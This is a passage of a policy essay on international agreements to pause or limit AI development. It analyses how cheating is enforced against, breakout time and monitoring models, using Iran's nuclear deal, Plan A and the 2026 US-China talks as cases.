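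Resuming development is usually the most credible threat, because a government can do it without allies and many of its own companies would welcome it. But it only brings back the race, so a state that would prefer racing to the agreement has little to fear from it. The threat may also become less credible as forecasts of danger improve. In the earlier worked example, a state that could tolerate its rival winning does better to hold back alone if a race is very likely to end in catastrophe. If its rival knows this, the rival can cheat and expect the other side to keep holding back. Evidence that AI is dangerous could therefore make both sides want an agreement while making it harder to enforce.

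Sanctions are fairly credible but slow, and they would do little about a model that already exists. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, so it has less left to threaten. Sabotage is more credible between rivals that already spy on each other, and it could take away some of the gain from cheating if it came before the training run finished. Force is the least credible response to a single training run, unless a government expects the run to give its rival permanent dominance.

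A government can make its threats more credible by preparing them before anyone cheats. Koch and colleagues recommend that it decide before signing which violations are likely and how it would respond. Egel and Vaynman cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which let other members bring back sanctions without leaving the agreement. An AI agreement could also borrow Patell and Guest's idea of keeping a country's chips abroad. If the host country seized them after a violation, the cheater would lose computing power and the injured state would not have to restart the race. But the host would first have to believe the accusation and be willing to anger a great power.

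### Violations that did not end agreements

Egel and Vaynman argue that cheating often does less damage than pessimists expect. Syria's use of chemical weapons did not lead many other states to use them, and North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not start a rush for nuclear weapons. They also note that the United States negotiated the INF Treaty while the Soviet Union was violating earlier agreements, including SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range missiles and bombers. But SALT II is a doubtful example because it never entered into force, and in 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing its limits, partly because of Soviet violations.

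Their other main example is stronger. In 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, and this one was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking satellites. Three members of Congress visited the site in 1987 and doubted that explanation. The United States stayed in the treaty but demanded that the Soviet Union tear the radar down, and in September 1989 Gorbachev agreed.

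American officials had reportedly told Moscow that the Senate was unlikely to approve START, a new treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, while the dispute over the radar continued. The threat was credible because the Senate could refuse, and it worked because Gorbachev wanted the treaty. Iklé's list of responses had concentrated on penalties, but in this case the Soviet Union stood to lose a future agreement it valued. Podvig and Woolf add that the two sides agreed on the basic facts about the radar, as they never did about the 9M729 missile.

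Treaty commissions settled many smaller disputes in private. The press article *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics* describes a report that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance sent to the Senate, based largely on the SALT commission's secret proceedings. Vance found that Moscow had exploited loopholes in SALT I but had not clearly violated it. He was trying to win support for SALT II at the time, so he had a reason to judge Moscow leniently.

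A quiet settlement can also mean that one side has decided to tolerate a violation. START barred Russia from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested a version of its single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. The treaty required visible differences between types, and there were none, so the treaty's commission agreed that Russia would mark the launchers with paint and attach a red box to the missile's container. Podvig and Woolf think the change to multiple warheads could count as a militarily significant violation, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed. The United States chose not to press the matter, and START remained in force until it expired in 2009.

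Podvig and Woolf explain that American and Russian treaties are normally designed to withstand even a significant violation and leave the other side time to respond. The Krasnoyarsk dispute lasted six years, but the unfinished radar was of little military use, so the United States could safely wait. It could not wait that long if a secret training run might give its rival a decisive lead.

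## Latency and breakout time

Some violations would leave much less time for a response than the Krasnoyarsk radar did. A country that enriches uranium for power stations already has the machines to make bomb material, and a country that has paused AI development still has its chips, its engineers and its last permitted model. Inspectors can be right that such a country is complying today and still have little idea where it will be in six months.

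Latency is the capacity to build a prohibited capability quickly from permitted materials, knowledge and facilities. Breakout time is how long a party that leaves or violates an agreement needs to reach the prohibited capability. The response window is the time in which the other side can still answer a violation before it becomes decisive. The other side can answer in time only if

detection delay + response delay < breakout time.

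Suppose breakout takes 12 months, inspectors need seven months to notice it, and the injured state needs three more to act. The state then has two months to spare. If breakout time drops to eight months, the state acts two months too late, even though its inspectors notice the breakout just as quickly as before.

### Iran's distance from a bomb

American negotiators built the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran around breakout time, which they defined as the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb itself would take longer. The Obama administration estimated breakout time at two to three months before the deal and at least a year under it. President Trump left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the following year. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran would need about 12 days.

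The estimates fell so far because most of the work of enrichment comes early. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need at a concentration of about 90 percent. Getting from 0.7 to 3.67 percent, the deal's limit, means removing about four-fifths of the material, while going from 60 to 90 percent means removing only a third of what remains by then.

The table uses the standard formula for enrichment work and assumes that one bomb takes 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. It also assumes 10,000 of Iran's older centrifuges, roughly the number Iran was running before the deal. The exact figures depend on how much uranium-235 the operators leave in the waste, and real plants would also need time to rearrange their centrifuges.

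| Starting material | Uranium needed | Share of the work still to do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 6,100 kg | 100% | 7 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 840 kg | 27% | 2 months |
| Enriched to 20% | 150 kg | 5% | 12 days |
| Enriched to 60% | 49 kg | 1% | 2 to 3 days |

Before the deal, Iran had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, so it was about two months from a bomb's worth. The deal cut the number of working centrifuges to 5,060 and the stockpile to about 200 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, a quarter of what one bomb would take. Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium with half as many centrifuges, which takes about a year on the table's assumptions. After the United States withdrew, Iran rebuilt its stockpile and enriched some of it to 20 percent and then, from April 2021, to 60 percent.

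Under the deal, inspectors could easily have detected a breakout in time, but now they had only days to do it. According to JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium* (2026), the IAEA is supposed to verify Iran's stockpile every month. A monthly check gives plenty of warning of a breakout that takes a year, but may miss one that takes 12 days. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that inspectors were actually visiting Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025.

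That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants, apart from a new one at Isfahan that Iran had just declared. The IAEA had planned to inspect the Isfahan plant on 13 June, the day the bombing began, and has never been inside, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in late February 2026, and the heavy fighting wound down in April.

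In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it still could not verify Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or its 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025) cites an interview in which the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the highly enriched uranium could supply as many as 10 bombs. Grossi said in June that it was widely thought to be still near Isfahan. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, and Iran refuses to discuss renewed inspections while Trump threatens further attacks.

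Nobody outside Iran can now give a reliable breakout time, because it depends on whether Iran can reach the uranium and how many centrifuges it has left. On the table's assumptions, even 1,000 of the older machines in a hidden plant could enrich 60 percent uranium into enough weapons-grade material for a bomb in under a month. The bombing probably lengthened Iran's breakout time, but it also left inspectors unable to monitor the material, so they might take far longer to notice a breakout. The deal, by contrast, had lengthened breakout time and shortened the time needed to detect a breakout. It collapsed because the United States left it, which no limit on centrifuges could have prevented.

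### A clock that runs while everyone complies

Iran's breakout time fell because Iran exceeded the nuclear deal's limits. In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, breakout time falls even while both countries keep their promises.

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind, and both freeze their capabilities. If the follower secretly resumes, it advances through its own research and by absorbing what the leader already knows. Absorption closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month and at first provides 81 percent of the follower's progress. Its contribution shrinks as the gap narrows, so the follower needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

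In the model, computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts one year into the pause therefore has twice the capacity of one that starts at the beginning, and it reaches the frozen leader in 8.61 months. One that starts after two years has four times the capacity and needs 5.74 months, although the visible gap has not changed. Inspectors who take ten months to notice a secret programme would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

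Gan then asks how much monitoring the two countries need and how much they will pay for. He gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for sole control of the technology, which they share equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The main payoffs are then:

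- mutual restraint: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- a mutual race: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- successful cheating: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2

The worst outcome, waiting while the rival advances, is worth 0.6, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring uncovers a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month. A cheater therefore gets through a response window of w months undetected with probability e<sup>−mw</sup>. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheater gets only 1.0. Cheating does not pay as long as

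2.5 ≥ 3.2e<sup>−mw</sup> + 1.0(1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>).

This simplifies to e<sup>mw</sup> ≥ 2.2/1.5, or m ≥ 0.383/w. The shorter the window, the more monitoring the countries need.

However, the countries will accept only limited monitoring. Monitoring that produces m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and each gains only 1.5 from restraint compared with racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The two limits on m meet when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If a country can restart immediately, the window equals the follower's catch-up time, which falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause.

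| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

By month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race, because a race is worth 1.0 and restraint would be worth 0.70 after they paid for the monitoring.

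At the start of the pause in this model, the minimum level of monitoring has only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret programme in time. That is enough to deter cheating by making it unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would probably succeed. To keep a cheater's chance of success below 10 percent, a government would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what both countries would pay for.

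### What moves the date

A slow response also takes up part of the window. If the injured country needs one month to restart, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two months, to month 10.9. The date also moves to month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six.

The countries can gain time by making restraint more valuable. Gan considers an agreement that commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader does, with inspectors to verify it. In his simulation of a three-year pause, this cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third. When he applies the same cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, the countries need a window of only 5.44 months, and the pause can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the necessary window to 3.45 months, and the pause then holds through month 31.8. The model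 stops applying at that point because a secret programme could no longer catch up in the roughly four months before the pause is due to end.

Rivals that are more alike have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so a voluntary pause cannot begin unless monitoring becomes cheaper. Between countries of equal capability, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead, so the length of a pause depends on how big a lead is decisive. The pause can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead requires 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, but it can't start if six months' worth is enough.

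The dates depend heavily on Gan's choices. His paper is a preprint, and he writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. He takes the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario work and calls the calibration illustrative. The model counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the military secrets that inspectors might learn, and its monitoring never produces a false alarm. When Gan replaces the game's risks with the much higher ones from his own simulation, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that neither side would believe the other's threat to restart it.

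The most important assumption is that a breakout is decisive once the follower passes the frozen leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full three years, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The breakout therefore matters only if the follower can do something decisive with its temporary lead. None of these doubts changes the direction of the effect. A fixed inspection schedule gives less protection every year as long as both sides keep adding chips that a secret programme could use.

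### Chips, copies and algorithms

Even chips in plain view can shorten breakout time. A country can buy them for permitted uses during a slowdown, then switch them to forbidden research the day it leaves the agreement. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) warns that such a stockpile could allow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. If a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented one, a slowdown that lets chips pile up could make it possible, leaving the world in more danger than no slowdown would have.

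A follower that steals the leader's model weights skips most of the work of catching up. In Gan's model, the follower takes 12 months to reach the leader's frontier, but with stolen weights it would start there. This kind of theft is also harder to stop than a secret training run. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state evading limits on training needs to tamper with many chips, while a state extracting a model from a protected system may need to tamper with only one.

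Better algorithms let a cheater do more with the same chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose limits on the scale of training, which inspectors would verify by tracking chips. They believe this approach would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that new methods could weaken it. They would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. That ban would be much harder to police than the training limits, because inspectors can't track ideas the way they track chips.

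### Making breakout slower

Governments can respond to latency by lengthening breakout time, as the Iran deal did. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) sets out the most detailed proposal of this kind, Plan A, which it recommends but does not predict will happen. The plan would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the transition should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

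The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains its main steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through power use and sales records, and move them into data centres that each country lets the other audit. AI development would continue under a ceiling that rises at the same rate for both countries. In the mid-2030s they would pause with AI systems at the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

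In Plan A, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan gives a cheater 12 months or less, but under different assumptions. Gan's follower secretly runs its entire national programme, which auditors in every large data centre would notice, and it only has to reach a frontier that already exists. The secret project in Plan A has few chips and has to go beyond the frontier.

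Under Plan A's assumptions, Gan's equations give a similar answer to Plan A's. Suppose a hidden project has 1.5 percent of a country's chips, uses the same share of them for research as an ordinary laboratory, and never gets more chips. It would need almost 12 years to make the progress that a full-speed national programme makes in the first 12 months. If its chip stock grew as fast as everyone else's, it would need only about three years. Controlling new chips therefore matters more than finding the last of the old ones. If better algorithms made each hidden chip four times as productive from the start, the 12 years would fall to six.

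These estimates are fragile. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and says that team members had different intuitions. Plan A would also make AI research public, which would help each side check the other but let a hidden project use new methods. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's knowledge lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so openness helps the follower catch up sooner. Alexander accepts that such a deal becomes impossible once a few scattered supercomputers can train a dangerous system, and he gives this as one reason to finish the work within a few decades.

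Limiting the number of chips would slow a breakout more directly. If neither country added computing power during a pause, the clock in Gan's model would stop. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant preferred a version of the plan that tightly restricts the supply of chips and lets algorithms improve. He thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Tight limits would also leave less computing power available for a breakout, but both countries would have to give up much of the economic growth that makes Plan A attractive.

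Hardware that enforces rules could shorten response time by blocking a forbidden training run at once, without waiting for a government to decide. Aarne and Petrie describe chips with an extra processor that blocks forbidden uses and a casing that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. If the blocs distrust each other, each chip could carry two such processors, one from each bloc, and lock whenever their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then cheat by using a hidden flaw in its own processor. The scheme would still need a registry of older chips without these controls, since a country could build a secret cluster from them.

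A scheduled restart limits how long a cheater can take advantage of the other side's pause. If a secret programme needs 5.74 months to catch up and the pause has five months left, the programme cannot overtake the leader before the leader restarts. But a shorter pause leaves less time for safety research. In Gan's simulations, a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 27 percent after a 12-month mutual pause and 7 percent after a 24-month one. These figures assume that the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 percent. Repeatedly renewing a short pause would not solve the problem, because catch-up time keeps shrinking and each renewal would have to be shorter than the last.

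Plan A proposes to deal with the stock of chips through a threat it calls mutually assured compute destruction. As Forethought describes it, almost all American data centres would be in Mongolia and almost all Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could reach them. The chips would run only while the rival kept sending them encrypted messages authorising them to continue. A country that caught the other cheating could stop the messages and destroy the buildings. This response would come within days and remove most of the cheater's computing power, a much harsher penalty than resuming the race, but it would not affect hidden chips or stolen weights.

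Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), objects that such vulnerable data centres could make a crisis worse. A government that expected to lose its chips might strike first or seize the ones within its reach, and either side might destroy the other's on a false alarm. He adds that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with interests of their own. False alarms are a serious danger because a shorter response delay leaves less time to check the evidence. Half the alarms from the AI monitor described earlier were false, and a government that acted on a false one within days would destroy the data centres of a country that had kept its word.

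## Whether arms control follows better political relations

Plan A would need the United States and China to agree on chip counts, audits and a way to destroy each other's data centres, and rivals seldom agree on anything so intrusive. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that states that might fight each other need arms control most but are too hostile to agree on it, while states friendly enough to agree hardly need it. If Gray was right, better monitoring would achieve little, because rivals would have to settle their political quarrels first, and by then they would have little reason to limit their weapons.

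People who cite this paradox may be making any of three claims:

- Better relations are necessary. Rivals do not sign serious limits until they get on better.
- Better relations are sufficient. Once rivals get on better, limits follow.
- Treaties have no effect of their own. States that sign them would have shown the same restraint anyway.

Gray's paradox depends only on the claims about necessity and lack of effect. The claim about sufficiency matters to anyone who hopes that better relations between Washington and Beijing would produce a treaty.

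### Treaties and relations since 1922

| Agreement | Relations before the signing | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, February 1922 | Wartime partners, but the United States and Japan were building fleets with each other in mind | Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, gave notice in 1934 and left at the end of 1936 |
| Partial test ban, August 1963 | Close to war over Cuba in October 1962, then a cautious thaw | Still in force |
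| SALT I, May 1972 | Détente, although the Vietnam War continued | Its successor stalled in the US Senate after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 |
| INF Treaty, December 1987, and START, July 1991 | Hostile until 1985, then improving quickly | The INF Treaty ended in 2019, and START expired on schedule in 2009 |
| New START, April 2010 | A deliberate "reset" after a low point over Georgia in 2008 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |

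Tensions eased somewhat before each of these signatures, which supports the claim that better relations are necessary. Disputes also delayed agreements. President Johnson was about to announce the start of the SALT talks in August 1968, but dropped the plan when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The talks opened 15 months later, under Nixon.

The easing was sometimes slight, though. Washington and Moscow signed the test ban less than ten months after the Cuban crisis, probably as much out of fear as goodwill. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that it took the crisis to make leaders take the threat of nuclear war seriously, and that nothing comparable has since shown them how much harm a failure to agree might do. A state can fear war with a rival without liking or trusting it. In May 1972 Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnamese harbours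 that Soviet ships were using, but still signed SALT I in Moscow later that month.

The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 produced both naval limits and a political settlement, in which Britain, the United States, Japan and France promised to respect each other's islands in the Pacific. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so Washington knew that Japan would accept six tons of battleship for every ten American tons, although its delegates were asking for seven. The Americans used this information to get a better ratio, but it did not create the wish for a deal, which came largely from the cost of the race.

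Better relations are not sufficient for arms control. In June 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty, although its relations with Russia were unusually good. The two countries had just signed the Moscow Treaty, which reduced their deployed warheads but included no inspections of its own. As Gray would have expected, the two governments took less interest in detailed limits when they were on friendly terms.

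New START shows that a treaty can outlast the relations that produced it. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but both countries still met the limits by the 2018 deadline, and in 2021 they extended the treaty for five years despite terrible relations. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended the treaty, blaming American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits on numbers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that the treaty expired in February 2026. The two countries had not negotiated a successor.

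When Russia suspended its participation in New START, the United States lost its inspections and the regular exchange of data about Russian forces. That loss counts against the claim that treaties have no effect, which Russia's promise to keep to the limits could otherwise support. If Moscow did not want more warheads, New START was not holding it back.

The ABM Treaty is better evidence that a treaty can restrain its members. In 2004, two years after leaving it, the United States began installing interceptors in Alaska that the treaty would have prohibited. But North Korea's missile programme had given Washington a new reason to build them, so the treaty may not have been the only thing holding it back before. The members of the 1922 treaty scrapped dozens of large warships, some unfinished, but that treaty may not have been the only restraint either, because Congress was already reluctant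 to pay for more ships.

### Signing when it is easiest

Governments sign agreements when signing is easiest, so simply comparing states with and without treaties can be very misleading. Suppose there are 100 pairs of rivals, 50 on fairly good terms and 50 hostile. Forty of the friendlier pairs sign a treaty, but only five of the hostile pairs do. Suppose also that the treaties have no effect, so 20 percent of friendlier pairs and 80 percent of hostile pairs race whether they sign or not.

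Of the 45 pairs that signed the treaty, 12 (27 percent) race, compared with 38 (69 percent) of the 55 that did not sign. The whole difference comes from which pairs signed, though it makes the treaty seem to prevent a great deal of racing.

The same problem can hide a real effect. If the treaty halved the risk of a race among hostile pairs, the rate among all the signatories would fall only from 27 to 22 percent, because so few hostile pairs signed. A fair test would compare hostile pairs that signed with equally hostile pairs that did not. Only five hostile pairs signed in this example, and there may not be many more in the historical record. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements of all kinds since 1713, but many of them were between states on good terms or were imposed on the loser of a war.

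Selection also makes it hard to test whether better relations are necessary. If the only evidence that relations have improved is that two governments signed a treaty, no case could disprove the claim. Testing it requires a separate measure of relations, such as trade, troop movements or what each government was telling its own officials.

### Agreements between rivals who distrust each other

Egel and Vaynman argue that states have reached agreements both when relations were good and when they were bad. They count SALT I and the Moscow Treaty as products of détente, and say the two sides negotiated the INF Treaty amid serious tension. That description fits the early years of the INF talks better than the end. The talks began in 1981, and Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983, when American missiles arrived in Europe. But by the time Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in 1987, they had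 met at Geneva and Reykjavik and relations were improving fast. The case shows that hostile states can usefully start talks, but it is weaker evidence that they can conclude a treaty while still hostile.

Egel and Vaynman also deny that arms control requires trust. A state needs to believe that its rival sees some benefit in an agreement, and monitoring can guard against cheating. For the same reason, they warn against waiting for relations to improve before negotiating.

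In her book, Vaynman goes further and argues that doubt about a rival can make an agreement more likely. She means doubt that comes from domestic politics. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest makes other governments less sure that the country will behave as it did before, even if they cannot tell whether it will behave better or worse. She defines uncertainty as greatest when a government sees an even chance that its rival has a strong incentive to cheat.

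This uncertainty can lead to an agreement in two ways, which Vaynman calls hedging and risking. In hedging, states that trust each other's restraint don't need a formal treaty, but if one of them becomes less predictable, they may write their understanding down and exchange some information. In risking, a state that was sure its rival would cheat starts to think the rival might not, and decides that an agreement is worth trying if the inspections are intrusive enough.

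A simple example shows why a state needs inspections to risk an agreement. Suppose an agreement is worth 3 to the state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 6 without inspections and 1 with them, because inspectors would give early warning. Inspections also lower the state's payoff by 0.7 whether or not the rival cheats, and having no agreement is worth 0.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Restraint without inspections | Restraint with inspections | Best choice |
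|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −5.1 | −1.3 | No agreement |
| 50% | −1.5 | 0.3 | An agreement with inspections |
| 10% | 2.1 | 1.9 | Restraint without inspections |

The state accepts intrusive inspections only when it is unsure of its rival. Better information would therefore help in some cases and hurt in others. An AI-generated assessment that raised the estimate from 50 to 90 percent would rule out an agreement. The state would have avoided a bad deal if the assessment was right, but lost a good one if it was wrong.

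Vaynman's opening example is the INF Treaty. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued about how much verification to demand, because they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and his party's midterm losses. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible. The evidence is thinner on the Soviet side, where she infers that leaders "must have wondered" whether American policy was changing. It is also hard to separate the effect of uncertainty about Gorbachev from the effect of his actual change of policy. As she and Egel point out, Soviet leaders in the mid-1980s came to think they needed less secrecy, which would have made inspections easier to accept even if nobody in Washington had been in doubt.

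The historian John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that states often use agreements to compete, whereas in Gray's paradox, an agreement is a sign that two states have become less competitive. Maurer distinguishes three purposes. Supporters of disarmament want fewer weapons and weaker military lobbies. Supporters of stability want to ban the weapons that reward a first strike. Others want to gain an advantage by limiting a rival more than themselves. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wanted both stability and advantage. In a May 1969 memo, he wrote that SALT could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

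A treaty cannot give both sides an advantage in the same thing, but Maurer describes several reasons rivals might still sign. They may gain in different places. In 1922 the United States got the larger battleship fleet, and Japan got an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific, which made Japan stronger near home. Rivals may also have different expectations about the future, a leader in political trouble at home may accept poor terms to secure a success, or one side may trick the other.

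If Maurer is right, governments can limit weapons without first improving their relations. But an agreement that each side signed for its own advantage may last only as long as that advantage does. For example, the American officials who saw the ABM Treaty as a temporary check on Soviet defences insisted on a clause that allowed withdrawal.

### Whether talks can improve relations

Negotiation may also cause the improvement in relations that skeptics think must come first. In Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits that declaration with helping to create the conditions for the INF Treaty and START. Their talks at Reykjavik a year later broke down over American missile defence, but they went on negotiating. Egel and Vaynman recount that American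 and Soviet experts also carried out joint experiments in measuring nuclear tests, which changed both governments' views of what their instruments could verify.

These examples do not prove that the talks built the trust. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons whatever Reagan said, and that could explain both the talks and the better relations. Détente in the early 1970s also involved years of negotiation, but it did not last the decade.

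Weisiger describes how talks can become another way to compete. If a government seems eager for arms control, its rival may demand political concessions in return. He thinks China may already treat its crisis hotline with Washington this way, since the more Americans stress its importance, the more China can show its resolve by not answering.

### The US-China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes them as trying to sustain a "fragile rapprochement". Three friendly meetings in seven months are too few to show whether this improvement in relations will last. In May both governments said they wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu,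 2026) compares their official accounts and finds that they meant different things by it.

| Date | What officials announced about AI | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
| 10 November | A planned exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release | Which models and which tests |
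| 19–20 November | Closer coordination on safety, and human involvement in military decisions | A written text on military uses |
| 20 November | Future "joint guardrails" | Their content, their timing and how they would apply |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the September terms, which come from a White House fact sheet. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Each government would first need to make its own companies report such incidents.

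Bessent, the treasury secretary, announced the exchange of testing methods in a speech in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but that Americans should have "no illusions" about their differences. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi, in Shenzhen, called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that this was a new position for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China win.

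None of these announcements limits the number of chips, the size of training runs or the abilities of models, and none provides for inspections. Trump, Xi and Putin were just as cautious about nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks.

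The competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power on advanced chips in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, Trump repeated that "whoever wins SI wins" and said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. That policy would rule out Plan A's proposal to put American chips where China could reach them.

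Maurer's account of arms control for advantage fits much of this record. In May, The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported Bessent's view that there would be no talks if China were ahead. The Chinese economist Cui Fan similarly said in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its lead. China has long refused to join three-way nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. It could object in the same way to any AI limit that froze the American lead.

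Skeptics think talks can achieve little more. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, although he thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), written after the May summit, concluded that strategic competition had not changed and that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts.

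Some observers are more hopeful. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that even a modest agreement could lay the foundation for later ones. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Fujimoto and Benz, who want AI researchers to help design arms control, think it may be too early for limits on military AI and suggest building confidence through openness in the meantime. The 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union came less than two months before the test ban, but the two countries had already been negotiating over nuclear tests for almost five years.

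Relations improved in 2026, but neither government accepted a limit on development. So far, this is evidence against the idea that better relations are sufficient for arms control. It is weaker evidence about whether they are necessary, because a supporter of Gray could answer that relations have not yet improved enough for a fair test.

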